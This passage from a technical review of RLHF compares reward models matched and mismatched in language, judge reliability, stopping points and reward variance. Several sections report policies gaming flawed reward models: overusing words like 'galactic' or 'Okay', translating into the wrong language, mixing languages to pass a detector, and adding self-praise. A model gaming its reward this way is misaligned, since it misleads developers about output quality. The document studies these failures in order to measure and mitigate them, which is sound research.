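The LM judges covered many more prompts, and Wu and colleagues cite the resulting narrow confidence intervals as a reason to trust the reversals. These intervals reflect only the variation between prompts. Using more prompts does not correct a judge's bias or show how much the policies would differ if the researchers repeated the training.

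### Comparing each policy with the SFT model

Wu and colleagues ranked policies trained with matched and mismatched reward models by their win rates against the SFT model, and never compared the two kinds of policy directly. Hong and colleagues also used the unoptimized model as the common baseline.

Even with a perfect judge, win rates against the SFT model can rank two policies in the wrong order, because a win rate ignores the size of each improvement. Suppose every SFT output on 100 prompts has a quality of zero. Policy A scores +3 on 60 prompts and −1 on the other 40. Policy B scores +1 on those 60 prompts and two more, and −2 on the remaining 38. B beats the SFT model 62% of the time and A beats it 60% of the time, but A beats B on 98 of the 100 prompts in a direct comparison.

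LM judges also sometimes prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. Xu and colleagues found such cycles on 4.0% of prompts when GPT-4 Turbo judged three models of clearly different quality, and on 8.5% when the three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced cycles on more than 20% of prompts in both cases. When the researchers used each of 20 models in turn as the common opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

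Part of the cause is position bias, a tendency to favour the first or second output shown. Wu and colleagues had PaLM-2-L judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For GPT-4 and the human judges, they randomized the order, which removes the bias on average but leaves more noise.

None of this systematically favours mismatched reward models, but it makes small differences in win rate less trustworthy. The practical reason for using a common opponent is that it requires fewer comparisons. Six reward models need six comparisons per language against the SFT model, but fifteen if each is compared with every other. The improvement from a full tournament may also be modest. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, it raised the correlation with human rankings from 95.0% to 96.4% after the correction for length.

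However, comparing two particular reward models directly takes fewer human judgments than testing each against the SFT model. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the human win rates of 71.4% and 67.6% imply that the Spanish reward model's choices would beat the English one's in 54.5% of direct comparisons. Detecting this would take about 970 judgments, compared with 4,600 for the two separate tests.

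### The stopping point

Policies change throughout reinforcement learning, so which policy is better may depend on when researchers compare them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives an example. Its policies learned to write short stories through online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories per prompt, and a generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text, picked the better one.

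To rate the policies, the researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. It was right for 79% of new pairs. This "Gold" evaluator also labelled the training data for the smaller reward models. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

In one comparison, the policy and both reward models had 4 billion parameters, and both reward models generated reasoning before a verdict. One was an off-the-shelf model, mismatched in domain because it had no training on stories. The other was trained on the Gold labels, which raised its agreement with the Gold evaluator on existing stories from 60.0% to 83.2%.

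| Point of comparison | Policy trained with the off-the-shelf model | Policy trained with the story-trained model | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating in each run | 542 | 803 | Story-trained, 82% |
| Step 450 | 414 | 577 | Story-trained, 72% |
| Step 460 | 542 | 501 | Off-the-shelf, 56% |

The mismatched reward model appears to train a better policy when the policies are compared only at step 460, but a worse one when they are compared at step 450 or by their peak ratings. The sharp changes between steps 450 and 460 also show how noisy a single measurement can be.

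Final scores favour a reward model that improves the policy slowly, because the policy has had less time to pass its best point and decline. Using peak scores instead favours a reward model that produces a good policy only briefly, and assumes that a developer could recognize when the policy was at its best. Here the same evaluator chose and scored the peak, so a run with more erratic ratings was more likely to reach a high peak by luck. The training signal would not have helped a developer find the peak, because between steps 320 and 460 the story-trained reward model's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the Gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

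The reversal did not occur with reward models that gave a verdict without reasoning first. With these, the story-trained model led throughout, peaking at 961 against 476.

The choice between peak and final scores also affects the size of the study's main result. Reasoning made the trained reward models more accurate on existing stories at every size, but the models that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak scores in seven of eight settings. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 points. Policies trained with reasoning models then lost an average of 130 points by the end of the run, while the others lost 60, so comparing final scores would widen the gap by about 70 points. Larger policies also peaked sooner under the reasoning models, at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and about step 320 for the 4-billion one.

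The result also depends on the evaluator. The Gold evaluator itself answers without reasoning and comes from the same Qwen3 family as the policies and reward models. Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the peak policies, and it chose the immediate-answer policy's story in only 42. High Gold ratings did not guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best immediate-answer policy began with the same line.

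Stopping too early can mislead in another way. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of reward after 1,000 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models wrote the marking criteria and acted as judge, the policy's average score rose from 53.9 to 59.6. When Qwen3-8B, the model the policy had started from, did both jobs, the score rose to 58.3. The reward from another family was slightly better, although it also came from stronger models. But the GPT-based run later reached 65.6, so less than half of its improvement had happened by the time of the comparison. Some benchmark scores that had looked flat rose only with longer training. With the same extra training, the Qwen-based run might have caught up or fallen further behind.

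The PPO experiments of Wu and colleagues have a similar weakness. Each summarization run lasted 3,000 steps, but the policy began to learn only after step 2,000. The Vietnamese reward model, which did so well under PPO, was among those that moved the policies furthest in that time. It may have led only because its policy learned faster, in which case the others would have caught up in a longer run, or its lead may be lasting. Comparing win rates at several points in each run, or between policies at the same KL divergence, would distinguish the two.

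## Whether a mismatch stops the policy from exploiting the reward model's flaws

A policy learns to produce whatever its reward model scores highly, even when the score is mistaken. Wu and colleagues suggest that a language mismatch can limit how much the policy exploits these mistakes, and they offer this as an explanation for why mismatched reward models sometimes did better. Suppose the word "insgesamt" ("overall") appeared mostly in the German summaries that raters liked. A reward model trained on these ratings might then score any summary containing the word higher. A German policy can exploit this flaw by writing "insgesamt" in every summary. A Turkish policy trained with the same reward model almost never writes German words, so it can raise its score only through features that summaries in both languages share, such as quality.

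Wu and colleagues call this a regularization effect. Regularization restricts a model so that it does not fit the peculiarities of its training signal. The usual form in RLHF is the KL penalty, which discourages every change to the policy, good or bad. A language mismatch would be more selective, because it would block only the exploitation of certain flaws and leave the policy free to improve. But a reward model trained on another language may be a worse judge of quality.

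### How much an unreachable flaw is worth

A simple model shows when the benefit outweighs the drawback. For a given prompt, let q be an output's true quality and r its score. Assume that q and r are jointly normal across the SFT model's outputs, with standard deviations s_q and s_r and correlation ρ.

Optimization multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β). With a normal distribution, this raises the average score by s_r²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. Quality rises with the score at a rate of ρ × s_q/s_r, so average quality increases by ρ × s_q × s_r/β. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is K = s_r²/(2β²), which means that s_r/β equals √(2K). Substituting this gives

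gain in true quality = ρ × s_q × √(2K)

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result that does not require normal distributions. The gain in quality equals the covariance, over the SFT model's outputs, between quality and the factor by which optimization changes each output's probability. Developers with a trusted measure of quality can therefore estimate this gain from the SFT model's samples, without training a policy.

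For a fixed divergence, only the correlation ρ distinguishes one reward model from another. ρ must be measured on this policy's outputs, so a flaw that those outputs never trigger does not reduce it.

Suppose quality and a surface artifact are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The matched reward model's score is quality plus the artifact plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mismatched model's score has the same amount of noise and gives quality a weight of 0.7. It overrates a different artifact, which the policy never produces.

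| | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Correlation with quality | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Gain in quality at K = 3.2 nats | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Gain in quality at β = 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| KL divergence at β = 1, in nats | 1.1 | 0.4 |

At the same divergence, the mismatched reward model trains the better policy even though it is less sensitive to quality, and this would hold until its weight on quality fell below 0.45. But if the matched reward model's weight on the artifact were 0.3 instead of 1, its correlation would be 0.86 and it would train the better policy. The matched model would also train the better policy if the mismatched one had a different flaw that the policy could exploit, with a weight above 0.6.

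At the same β, the matched reward model trains the better policy even in the original example. An artifact unrelated to quality increases the matched policy's divergence without making its outputs worse. The matched policy would be worse at equal β only if the artifact reduced quality, with a correlation between the two below −0.3.

Best-of-n holds the divergence roughly constant because every reward model chooses from the same number of outputs. If a mismatch helps by keeping the policy from reaching some of the reward model's flaws, the benefit should be clearest in the best-of-64 experiments. But with PaLM-2-L as the judge, matched and mismatched reward models had almost identical average win rates on summaries. Either the matched ones had few flaws that the policies could exploit, or their better handling of the language made up for those flaws.

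The second possibility would fit an odd result from the same experiments, in which matched reward models were more accurate on rated summaries but did not produce better policies. The rated summaries came from several models and from people. If the better writers used a certain word more often, that word would correlate with quality in the rated data, but perhaps not among a single policy's outputs. Suppose the artifact in the example above has a correlation of 0.5 with quality in the rated data and none in the policy's outputs. For normal distributions, ranking accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between reward and quality. The matched reward model would then rank 81% of rated pairs correctly and the mismatched one 80%, but on pairs of the policy's own outputs, the matched model would rank 73% correctly and the mismatched one 80%.

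This shows only that the hypothesis can explain the result. A badly placed cut-off between "yes" and "no" ratings, discussed earlier, would also make mismatched reward models look less accurate than they are.

### Where the formula fails

In this model, true quality keeps rising with K whenever ρ is positive, but real policies often get worse after a point. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also assumed normally distributed rewards and errors, and compared its predictions with best-of-n experiments. The observed overoptimization did not follow the predicted curve, possibly because the model covers only the mildest form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score.

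Extreme errors are more dangerous. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the gain in reward can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence if very high scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, where huge overestimates are much more common. A policy can then earn a very high reward from a few bad outputs while staying close to the SFT model, so a KL penalty does not protect quality. If a mismatch kept the policy from exploiting such an error, it would help more than the formula suggests. But it could equally introduce one, because the reward model was not trained on ratings of text in the policy's language.

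*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more cautious version of the argument, with a guaranteed minimum gain in true reward based on the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. Measured in standard deviations of quality, this guarantee can be at most

(1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ

times the square root of the divergence. For the two reward models in the example, the factor is 0.38 and 0.51. The one with the higher correlation again has the advantage, but a developer can count on much less than the normal model promises.

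### The evidence from the language experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the hypothesis indirectly. They used all six summarization reward models to score held-out examples from the datasets used to train the policies in each language. They then fitted a bag-of-words regression, which predicts a summary's score from its words, ignoring their order. On average, the regression explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model matched the language and 63% when it did not. They conclude that reward models are more likely to overfit to word patterns in their own language.

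The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is very small, and the paper gives no margin of error. The 63% matters more. Individual words predicted the mismatched reward models' scores almost as well as they predicted the matched models' scores, and the policy could write all of those words. If the mismatched models were insensitive to the words of the policy's language, a bag-of-words regression should have explained their scores much less well. This does not prove that the mismatched models had flaws, because words also carry information about quality. For example, a summary of an article about an earthquake should probably mention the earthquake.

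The slightly lower win rates with translated ratings, described earlier, are also only weak evidence that a mismatch prevents exploitation. A reward model trained on translations can acquire flaws in the policy's language, but translation errors could also explain the drop. Most of the drop came from the English ratings, whereas a benefit from mismatch should appear with every source language. Wu and colleagues could have estimated how much translation errors lower win rates by translating ratings into another language and back, as they did with the SFT examples, and training a matched reward model on those ratings.

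They also point out that mismatched reward models won less often when the target-language reward model was the judge. If a matched policy exploits flaws in its reward model, that reward model will overrate the policy's outputs. But under best-of-64, the matched reward model cannot lose when it is also the judge, as explained earlier.

The pattern under PPO is more informative, but it can arise without flaws tied to a language. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 English reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The runs differed only in random seed and, for pretraining, in the sample of text. The reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy, but two from different pretraining runs chose a different best output out of 16 more than half the time. Each rated its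 own selections higher than the others did, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

In that study, each reward model started from an SFT model, so a matched reward model and its policy shared starting weights as well as a language. If the matched policy was better at exploiting its reward model, the shared weights could be the reason.

KL divergence gives little support to the hypothesis. A policy that finds more to exploit might move further from the SFT model, and in the published PPO results for summaries, matched policies moved 1.58 nats on average and mismatched ones 1.35. But the whole difference comes from the Vietnamese policy, which moved a long way with most reward models. Without it, the averages are 1.02 and 1.04 nats. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that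 a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

Wu and colleagues found no clear relation between KL divergence and win rate, and concluded that they had not observed overoptimization. This fits poorly with the explanation that matched policies do worse because they overoptimize, but it does not refute it, because exploiting the reward model's flaws can increase divergence without making the policy better or worse. They also compared the end points of different runs, which cannot show whether quality rose and then fell within a single run.

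None of these tests examines what the policies wrote. Their results are compatible with a small regularization effect, but other explanations fit each result at least as well.

### Flaws that cross the language barrier

The hypothesis depends on the reward model's knowledge of quality transferring between languages without its flaws, but both depend on the same network. A multilingual model can judge Turkish summaries after training on German ratings because it represents similar content in the two languages in similar ways. If it has learned to overrate the German word "insgesamt" ("overall"), it may also overrate the Turkish equivalent.

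Many flaws, such as a preference for long answers, headings or a confident tone, do not involve particular words and can persist through any change of language. The dialogue reward models in the language study depended partly on length, and a policy can write long answers in Russian as easily as in English.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) provides direct evidence of flaws at the level of words. It used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a set of questions about values. The models differed widely, as one would expect if many flaws are particular to one reward model. But they also overvalued frequent tokens, a bias that could appear in any language.

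A policy can switch languages to exploit its reward. *Mending the Holes* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for translation, used reward components that worked across languages. It reports that policies could raise these scores by translating into the wrong language, so the researchers added a check that gives a positive reward only for translations into the requested language. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), a policy had to reason in the language of the question, while a stronger model judged its reasoning. The policy often mixed in many English and Chinese words but used enough of the required language to pass an automatic detector.

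In both studies, the policy gained from using a language in which the reward was easier to earn. A Turkish policy trained with a German reward model could in principle do the same. The KL penalty discourages this, and Wu and colleagues' policies probably changed too little during training for it to be common. However, Wu and colleagues did not report how often their policies used foreign words.

### Which flaws a policy finds

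A language mismatch protects better against a word-level flaw when the policy rarely writes the word that triggers it. If a foreign word appears in one of every 10,000 outputs of the SFT model, the chance that any of the 64 candidates for a prompt in best-of-64 contains it is only 0.6%, so the flaw does almost no harm.

Reinforcement learning offers less protection. If the word adds one point to an output's score and β is 0.1, the exact solution of the training objective multiplies the word's odds by about 22,000, which would put it in more than two thirds of outputs. But the policy has to write the word before training can reinforce it. The PPO runs for summaries updated the policy for 1,000 steps with batches of 32, which would produce the word only about three times. A longer run or a larger batch would give the policy more chances to write it.

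Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this process by adding known flaws to a reward. An LM judge scored answers against a written list of criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if an answer had a certain feature: specific words, a blessing, self-praise or an unusual format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with each of the four flaws on a set of instruction-following tasks and a set of health tasks.

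The policy learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight runs. The two exceptions were the run that rewarded blessings in instruction-following tasks and the run that rewarded the special format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the policy's ordinary answers for it to discover them, though longer training might have changed this. These two runs are the best available support for the idea that a policy does not exploit a flaw if it rarely writes the text that triggers it.

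The timing of the other runs is less reassuring. For the first 60 steps, the researchers divided the odds of each feature in good answers by its odds in bad ones, so a ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers.

| Flaw, instruction-following tasks | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Special format | 0.86 | 301 |
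| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Policies were quicker to find features that tended to accompany success. Reward models usually acquire their flaws from features that accompanied good outputs in the ratings, so these flaws may be especially easy to find. Specific words were also the easiest feature to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the words every time but the format only 66% of the time. Exploiting the words lowered the policy's score on a separate instruction-following test to 27.3, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the flaw.

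Flaws also spread more easily if they work on many prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small network to multiply single digits, using a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each of 64 problems as well as the correct one. At the start, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but the share ended at 16.0% when the checker accepted the same wrong answer to every problem. In that second case, a higher learning rate raised it by a further 57 percentage points.

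This happens because all the prompts train the same parameters, so accepting or rejecting the wrong answer on one prompt makes it more or less likely on all of them. The effect vanished when each problem had separate parameters.

A word that raises the reward model's score for any summary is similar to an answer that earns reward on every problem. If a mismatch keeps the policy from using that word, it removes a flaw that training would probably amplify. But length and layout also affect the score on almost every prompt, and the policy can still exploit them in any language.

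### Replacing one flaw with another

Blocking one flaw does not necessarily make the policy better, because the policy can learn to exploit others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by adding a length penalty when training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and a public reward model. They used four random seeds per penalty size. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

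Tests on existing outputs would not have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of outputs can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or did harm, even if the true quality of those outputs is known. The same reward model and correction can produce any of these results, depending on the initial policy.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem after trying to repair a reward model. They first trained policies for counselling and story writing with ordinary reward models. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and nearly all the stories came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Scores on external benchmarks rose and then fell, from 58.9 to 54.8 for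 the stories, while the reward kept rising.

For counselling, the researchers then had a language model list the habits the reward model seemed to encourage. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the better reply had none of these habits, added them to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained with the new version again improved and then declined, and it developed mostly different habits.

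Changing the language of the ratings is a cruder intervention than either of these. It may stop the policy from exploiting "Okay" or "galactic", but it also introduces new flaws from different raters and texts. Some of the counselling habits, such as asking several questions at once or ending with a choice between two options, would work in any language. A mismatch therefore replaces one set of exploitable flaws with another. Whether the new set is less harmful depends on the particular reward model and policy, which would explain why mismatched reward models sometimes train better policies without being better on average. Differences in source quality could produce the same pattern, and some reward errors may help by speeding up learning.

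If the matched and mismatched reward models have different flaws, averaging their scores should work better than choosing one model. Suppose the mismatched reward model in the earlier example also has a reachable artifact, with a weight of 0.5. Its correlation with quality falls to 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the matched one. The average of the two scores has a correlation of 0.79 if their artifacts are unrelated, but only 0.72 if both models overrate the same artifact.

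Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general rule. If J reward models have errors of equal variance v and an average correlation of c between them, the variance of the error in their mean score is

v × (1/J + c × (J − 1)/J)

Adding reward models shrinks the error particular to each one but leaves the error they share. Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. Several reward models may all give an output a high score because it is good or because they all overrate it, and only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases.

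Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging reward models from different pretraining runs reduced reward hacking more than averaging ones that differed only in fine-tuning. It did not eliminate habits that all the models rewarded, such as wordy summaries and formulaic answers. Wu and colleagues did not try averaging. They trained a single German-English reward model on both sets of ratings, and it did not improve on the English one. That result is little evidence about whether two separate reward models would correct each other.

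### Counting flaws in the trained policies

A direct test would count how often matched and mismatched policies use the features that their reward models overrate. Researchers could find these features by looking for words, phrases and formats that raise a reward model's score among outputs that people rated equally good. They would then measure how common each feature is in the outputs of the SFT model and of each optimized policy, comparing the policies at similar KL divergence. They should also measure features such as length, confidence and copying from the source text, because a policy that can't exploit one flaw may exploit another more.

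The hypothesis predicts that a matched policy will use the words its reward model scores highest much more than the SFT model does, and that a mismatched policy will show a smaller increase in the features its own reward model overrates. Human judges could then compare the two policies' outputs before and after an editor removes these features. If a matched policy loses because it exploits its reward model's flaws, removing the features should reduce the gap between the policies.

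Detecting an increase from 5% to 10% in the share of outputs that contain a word takes about 430 outputs from each policy, and a program can do the counting. For best-of-64, researchers would not need to train any policies, because they can use every reward model to select from the same stored samples.

Researchers could test the assumption about language more cleanly by adding a known flaw, as Wang and colleagues did. They could alter the German ratings so that summaries containing "insgesamt" score higher than they deserve, then train a reward model on the result. A German policy trained with that reward model should learn to overuse the word. If a Turkish policy trained with the same reward model starts to overuse the Turkish equivalent, the flaw has transferred to Turkish along with the reward model's ability to judge quality.

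## Whether a reward model separates the policy's outputs

A reward model can train a policy poorly even if it has no flaws for the policy to exploit. If it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to generate, the policy learns slowly, even when the scores rank the outputs correctly. A less accurate reward model that separates the policy's outputs more widely may then train a better policy in the same time. This could explain why some mismatched reward models train better policies, but only if the mismatch increases the separation. Razin and colleagues developed the theory and tested it by varying how closely a reward model's training data matched the policy's outputs. In their main experiment, the matched data gave the wider separation.

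### Reward variance

For one policy and one prompt, the definition is

reward variance = average of (r(y) − r̄)²

where y is an output sampled from the policy, r(y) is its score, and r̄ is the average score of the policy's outputs for that prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled outputs. Texts that the policy practically never writes contribute nothing, however extreme their scores. Ranking accuracy, by contrast, depends only on the order of the scores and ignores the gaps between them.

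Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. For each reward model, Razin and colleagues scored ten outputs for each of 500 prompts, then shifted and rescaled the 5,000 scores together to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Some of that variance arises because some prompts get higher-scoring outputs than others. The rest comes from differences between outputs for the same prompt, and only this part counts as reward variance. A value of 0.63 therefore means that about 63% of the total variance is between outputs for the same prompt. The other 37% doesn't help train the policy, because the policy has no control over which prompts it gets.

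### Why small gaps slow training

A language model computes a number called a logit for each option and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. In the simplest case, every complete output has its own logit. Without a KL penalty, policy-gradient training then changes the logit of output y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

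where π(y) is the output's current probability. A rare output hardly moves because π(y) is close to zero. A common output hardly moves if its score is close to the average. When reward variance is low, practically every output is either rare or close to average, so the whole gradient is near zero. This is true whether the policy's outputs are all good or all bad.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for real language models, which write one token at a time and use the same parameters for every output. The size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each round of updates. Adam, the usual optimizer, enlarges small updates, but it rescales a whole batch at once, so prompts with low reward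 variance still contribute little to the update compared with the others.

In three of the seven text-generation datasets examined, many prompts had almost no reward variance under the pretrained model, even though its outputs scored poorly. Supervised fine-tuning can still improve the model on such prompts because it directly raises the probability of a given answer. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the examples let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

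The 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues turns the limit on the gradient into a limit on training time. For true quality to rise by a given amount, training takes at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A standard deviation to the power 2/3 is a variance to the power 1/3. The proof must also rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient, which keeps the policy close to its starting point for a long time. The constant depends on the desired improvement, the KL coefficient, the maximum output length and how strongly the parameters affect the logits.

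Because of the cube root, moderate differences in variance have little effect on this limit. Halving the variance raises the minimum time by 26%, and a tenfold increase requires the variance to fall by a factor of 1,000. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so a policy may learn slowly even when the variance is high. It may also learn the wrong thing quickly.

### Two reward models and three outputs

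Suppose a policy writes summaries A, B and C with equal probability, and their true quality is 1, 0 and −1. One reward model ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal rewards. Another spaces its rewards widely but ranks C above B. The policy's average output quality starts at zero. The table shows the average after a single update that adds π(y) × (r(y) − r̄) to each logit. The last two rows, on GRPO and best-of-2, are explained below.

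| | Small gaps, correct order | Large gaps, one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B and C | 0.01, 0, −0.01 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.67 |
| Average quality after one ordinary update | 0.002 | 0.127 |
| Average quality after one GRPO-style update | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Average quality with best-of-2 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

With the ordinary update, the less accurate reward model improves the policy more than 50 times as much.

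In this example, a developer could multiply the small scores by 100. With many prompts, that may not be enough, because a single multiplier widens the gaps on all of them. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary runs that scaling up the rewards did not change their results. They point out that training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs, so when the true gradient is tiny, random error may make up most of the estimate, and scaling amplifies that error too.

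GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, so tiny gaps between scores have as much influence as large ones. Under GRPO, the more accurate reward model in the example trains the better policy. GRPO should therefore remove much of the disadvantage of low variance when the scores come from a learned reward model.

Rescaling rewards cannot separate answers that have the same reward. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that when every reward is +1 or −1, the GRPO gradient for a prompt is still at most proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. A low standard deviation then means that nearly all the answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong.

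Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025, *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*) try to speed up GRPO by adjusting the scores. Their method increases the variance as much as possible while keeping the scores within fixed limits, preserving their mean and never reversing the order of two answers. For four equally likely answers with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted scores would be 1, 1, 0 and 0. This raises the variance fivefold, but the best answer no longer scores higher than the second best. They report that the adjustment made training more efficient. If GRPO still divides by the standard deviation afterwards, the division cancels any change in the scores' overall scale, so the benefit must come from the change in their relative spacing.

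### Accuracy alone does not determine speed

Razin and colleagues prove two consequences of the time limit, in a simplified setting where every output has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient.

The first result is that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that misorders almost every pair of outputs can train it quickly. With 1,000 possible outputs, the fast reward model may rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly. It scores one very good output far above the rest and misorders every pair that does not include that output. The policy then moves quickly towards the good output, in a time roughly inversely proportional to the output's initial probability. This is an extreme case, and the full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly, so the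 theorem does not imply that inaccurate reward models are better.

It also follows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and one reward model gives +1 to the first answer and −1 to everything else, while another does the same for the second answer. If a policy writes the rewarded answer with probability p, the reward variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0.84 for p = 0.3 but only 0.0004 for p = 0.0001. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second, although both reward an excellent answer.

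If a language mismatch keeps the reward model's flaws out of the policy's reach, it can therefore also slow the policy's training. A word that the policy never writes cannot mislead it, but that word also adds nothing to the reward variance. In the previous section's example, the variance was 2.25 for the matched reward model and 0.74 for the mismatched one, and the unreachable artifact accounted for two thirds of the difference.

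### Training reward models on the policy's own outputs

Razin and colleagues ran the main experiment on Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 example answers. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers by various other models. They used about 33,000 prompts to train reward models and 8,300 to train the policy.

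The researchers trained five reward models, each starting from the SFT model and using labels from ArmoRM. The models differed in how many training prompts came with a pair of the policy's own answers instead of a pair from UltraFeedback. This varies the mismatch in output distribution while keeping the language, base model, prompts and labeller the same. For comparison, the table includes ArmoRM and an altered version of it, in which the researchers shrank the scores to a thousandth of their size on half of the policy's training prompts.

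| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy outputs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy outputs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

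As the share of the policy's own outputs fell, the reward variance and accuracy on those outputs also fell, while accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs mostly rose. A developer who relied on a benchmark of other models' answers would have chosen the reward model with the largest mismatch, although it had the lowest variance and accuracy of the five on the outputs it would have to score.

The researchers then trained the policy with each reward model, using RLOO with two outputs per prompt and repeating every run three times. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback outputs but not on the policy's outputs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Matched data worked better here, which is evidence against a benefit from this kind of mismatch.

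The altered ArmoRM ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. This case is artificial because the altered model gave the policy practically nothing to learn from on half of the prompts. The unaltered ArmoRM is a more natural example. For roughly the first two epochs, training with one of the five learned reward models raised ArmoRM's score more than training with ArmoRM itself. ArmoRM had a lower reward variance than any of the five because about three quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts.

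The learned reward models lost their lead with longer training, as true quality levelled off sooner under them and in some cases fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also reached a given true quality at a smaller KL divergence. This is consistent with the formula in the previous section, in which the gain at a fixed divergence depends only on how well the reward correlates with quality. High variance helps a policy reach that divergence sooner.

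### How well variance predicts the gain

Razin and colleagues calculated how well each property of a reward model predicted the increase in true quality after one epoch, using the five trained reward models and the altered ArmoRM. They also ran four variants with the smaller Pythia-1B, some of which changed the SFT data, the ground truth or the normalization method.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with true gain, Pythia-2.8B | Range in the four variants |
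|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.26 to 0.41 |
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | −0.28 | 0.05 to 0.42 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | −0.51 | −0.51 to 0.03 |
| Average of variance and both accuracies | 0.94 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

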